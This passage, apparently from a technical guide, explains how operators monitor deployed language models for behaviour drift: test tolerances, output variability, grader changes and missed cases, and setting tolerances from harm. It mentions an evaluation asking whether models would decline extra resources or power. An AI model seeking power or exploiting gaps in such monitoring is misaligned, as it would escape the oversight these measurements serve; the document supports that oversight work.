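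In a translation experiment, the tolerance ε was 0.0072, the estimated distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with examples in the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a stronger translator, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger models, the same procedure gave a tolerance of 0.0604, because adding examples improved the larger Llama much more. The test then did not detect a difference between the larger Llama and the larger Aya in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was about 50% higher. A tolerance based on a reference change can therefore be too generous if that change is large.

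This test also gets slower to detect a change the longer it runs on an unchanged system. After 1,000 prompts, a tolerance of 0.0038 alone divides the wealth by about 45, and evidence from a later change has to make up that loss first. An e-detector avoids this by adding a new stake each day.

### How much an unchanged system varies

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) reports how much two small models' answers varied when prompts were repeated, measured as the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. At a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness from sampling, this ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, it was about 0.99 for both.

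These figures describe wording, so they are weak evidence of how much a behaviour measure varies. A model can phrase every answer differently and still refuse the same requests. Nicholson also excluded refusals from the data.

Kaplan measured how much behaviour varied when each of 40 model configurations answered the same questions twice. On the 180 questions about whether the model would decline extra resources or power, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two sets of answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance, so the calculated intervals were about right.

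Calculating the noise margin correctly required treating reworded versions of a question as related, because their answers tended to agree. This agreement made the variance of some comparisons up to three times as large as it would be for independent answers, so an operator who ignored it would make the noise margin too small.

Results from the same model on different server instances also varied by up to about 3 points. The evidence that the servers caused this is weak, because the differences were no longer significant once Kaplan excluded answers that took no position. If such differences are real, asking more questions won't remove them, but the operator can run both versions on the same server or average over several.

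### When the grader changes

A behaviour measure can also move because the grader has changed. If the true refusal rate is *b*, the measured rate is

m = s × b + f × (1 − b),

where *s* is the share of real refusals that the grader marks as refusals and *f* is the share of other responses that it wrongly marks as refusals. Suppose *s* is 95% for both an old and a new grader, but *f* rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

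| Responses graded | True refusal rate | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from the reference period | 5% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Current, unchanged system | 5% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Current, stricter system | 6% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

A rise from 5.2% to 6.2% can come from a new grader or a stricter system. Regrading the stored responses with the new grader distinguishes the two. If their rate rises to 6.2%, the new grader accounts for the increase. If it stays at 5.2%, the responses have changed.

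Re-grading is also precise, because both graders score the same text. When Kaplan scored 600 replies a second time with the same grader, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. At that rate, re-grading 10,000 responses would change the measured refusal rate by about 0.12 points by chance, so a one-point shift would be much larger than the chance variation.

There appear to be no published cases of a changed grader causing apparent drift in a deployed model, but an operator who uses a hosted model as the grader might not know when the grader changes. Re-grading a few thousand stored responses every month would reveal such a change. Scoring old and current responses together, as Richter and colleagues do, also helps, because a new grader then affects both.

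Cases that a grader misses shrink the measured change, even when the same grader is used on both versions. Kaplan argues that a fixed grader's biases cancel in this comparison, which is true of a constant error but not of missed cases. Kaplan's grader for medical advice recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. With it, a real rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers would appear as about 7.7, so the operator would need to reduce the tolerance by the same proportion.

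### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should be based on the harm a change would do. Suppose an assistant handles 2 million health requests a month, and the operator decides that 10,000 extra refusals a month would justify reversing an update. The tolerance for health requests is then 10,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5 percentage points. That would be far too loose for the harassment rate that Williams and colleagues measured at OpenAI, which would have to rise almost tenfold to exceed it. Rises and falls may also need different tolerances, since refusing fewer dangerous requests does a different kind of harm from refusing more ordinary ones.

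Measurement noise determines whether the operator can enforce that tolerance. The margin added to the tolerance should cover random variation, which the operator can reduce by collecting more data. More data doesn't reduce a persistent difference between servers, so a tolerance smaller than that difference would cause repeated alarms. If the harm justifies a tolerance of 0.5 points but servers differ by 3, the operator should improve the measurement. Raising the tolerance to 3 points would stop the alarms, but it would mean accepting 60,000 extra refusals a month.

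Like a CUSUM, the tolerance needs a fixed reference period. If each update were compared only with the previous version, five updates that each raised refusals by 0.4 points would all pass a 0.5-point test, even though refusals had risen by 2 points in total.
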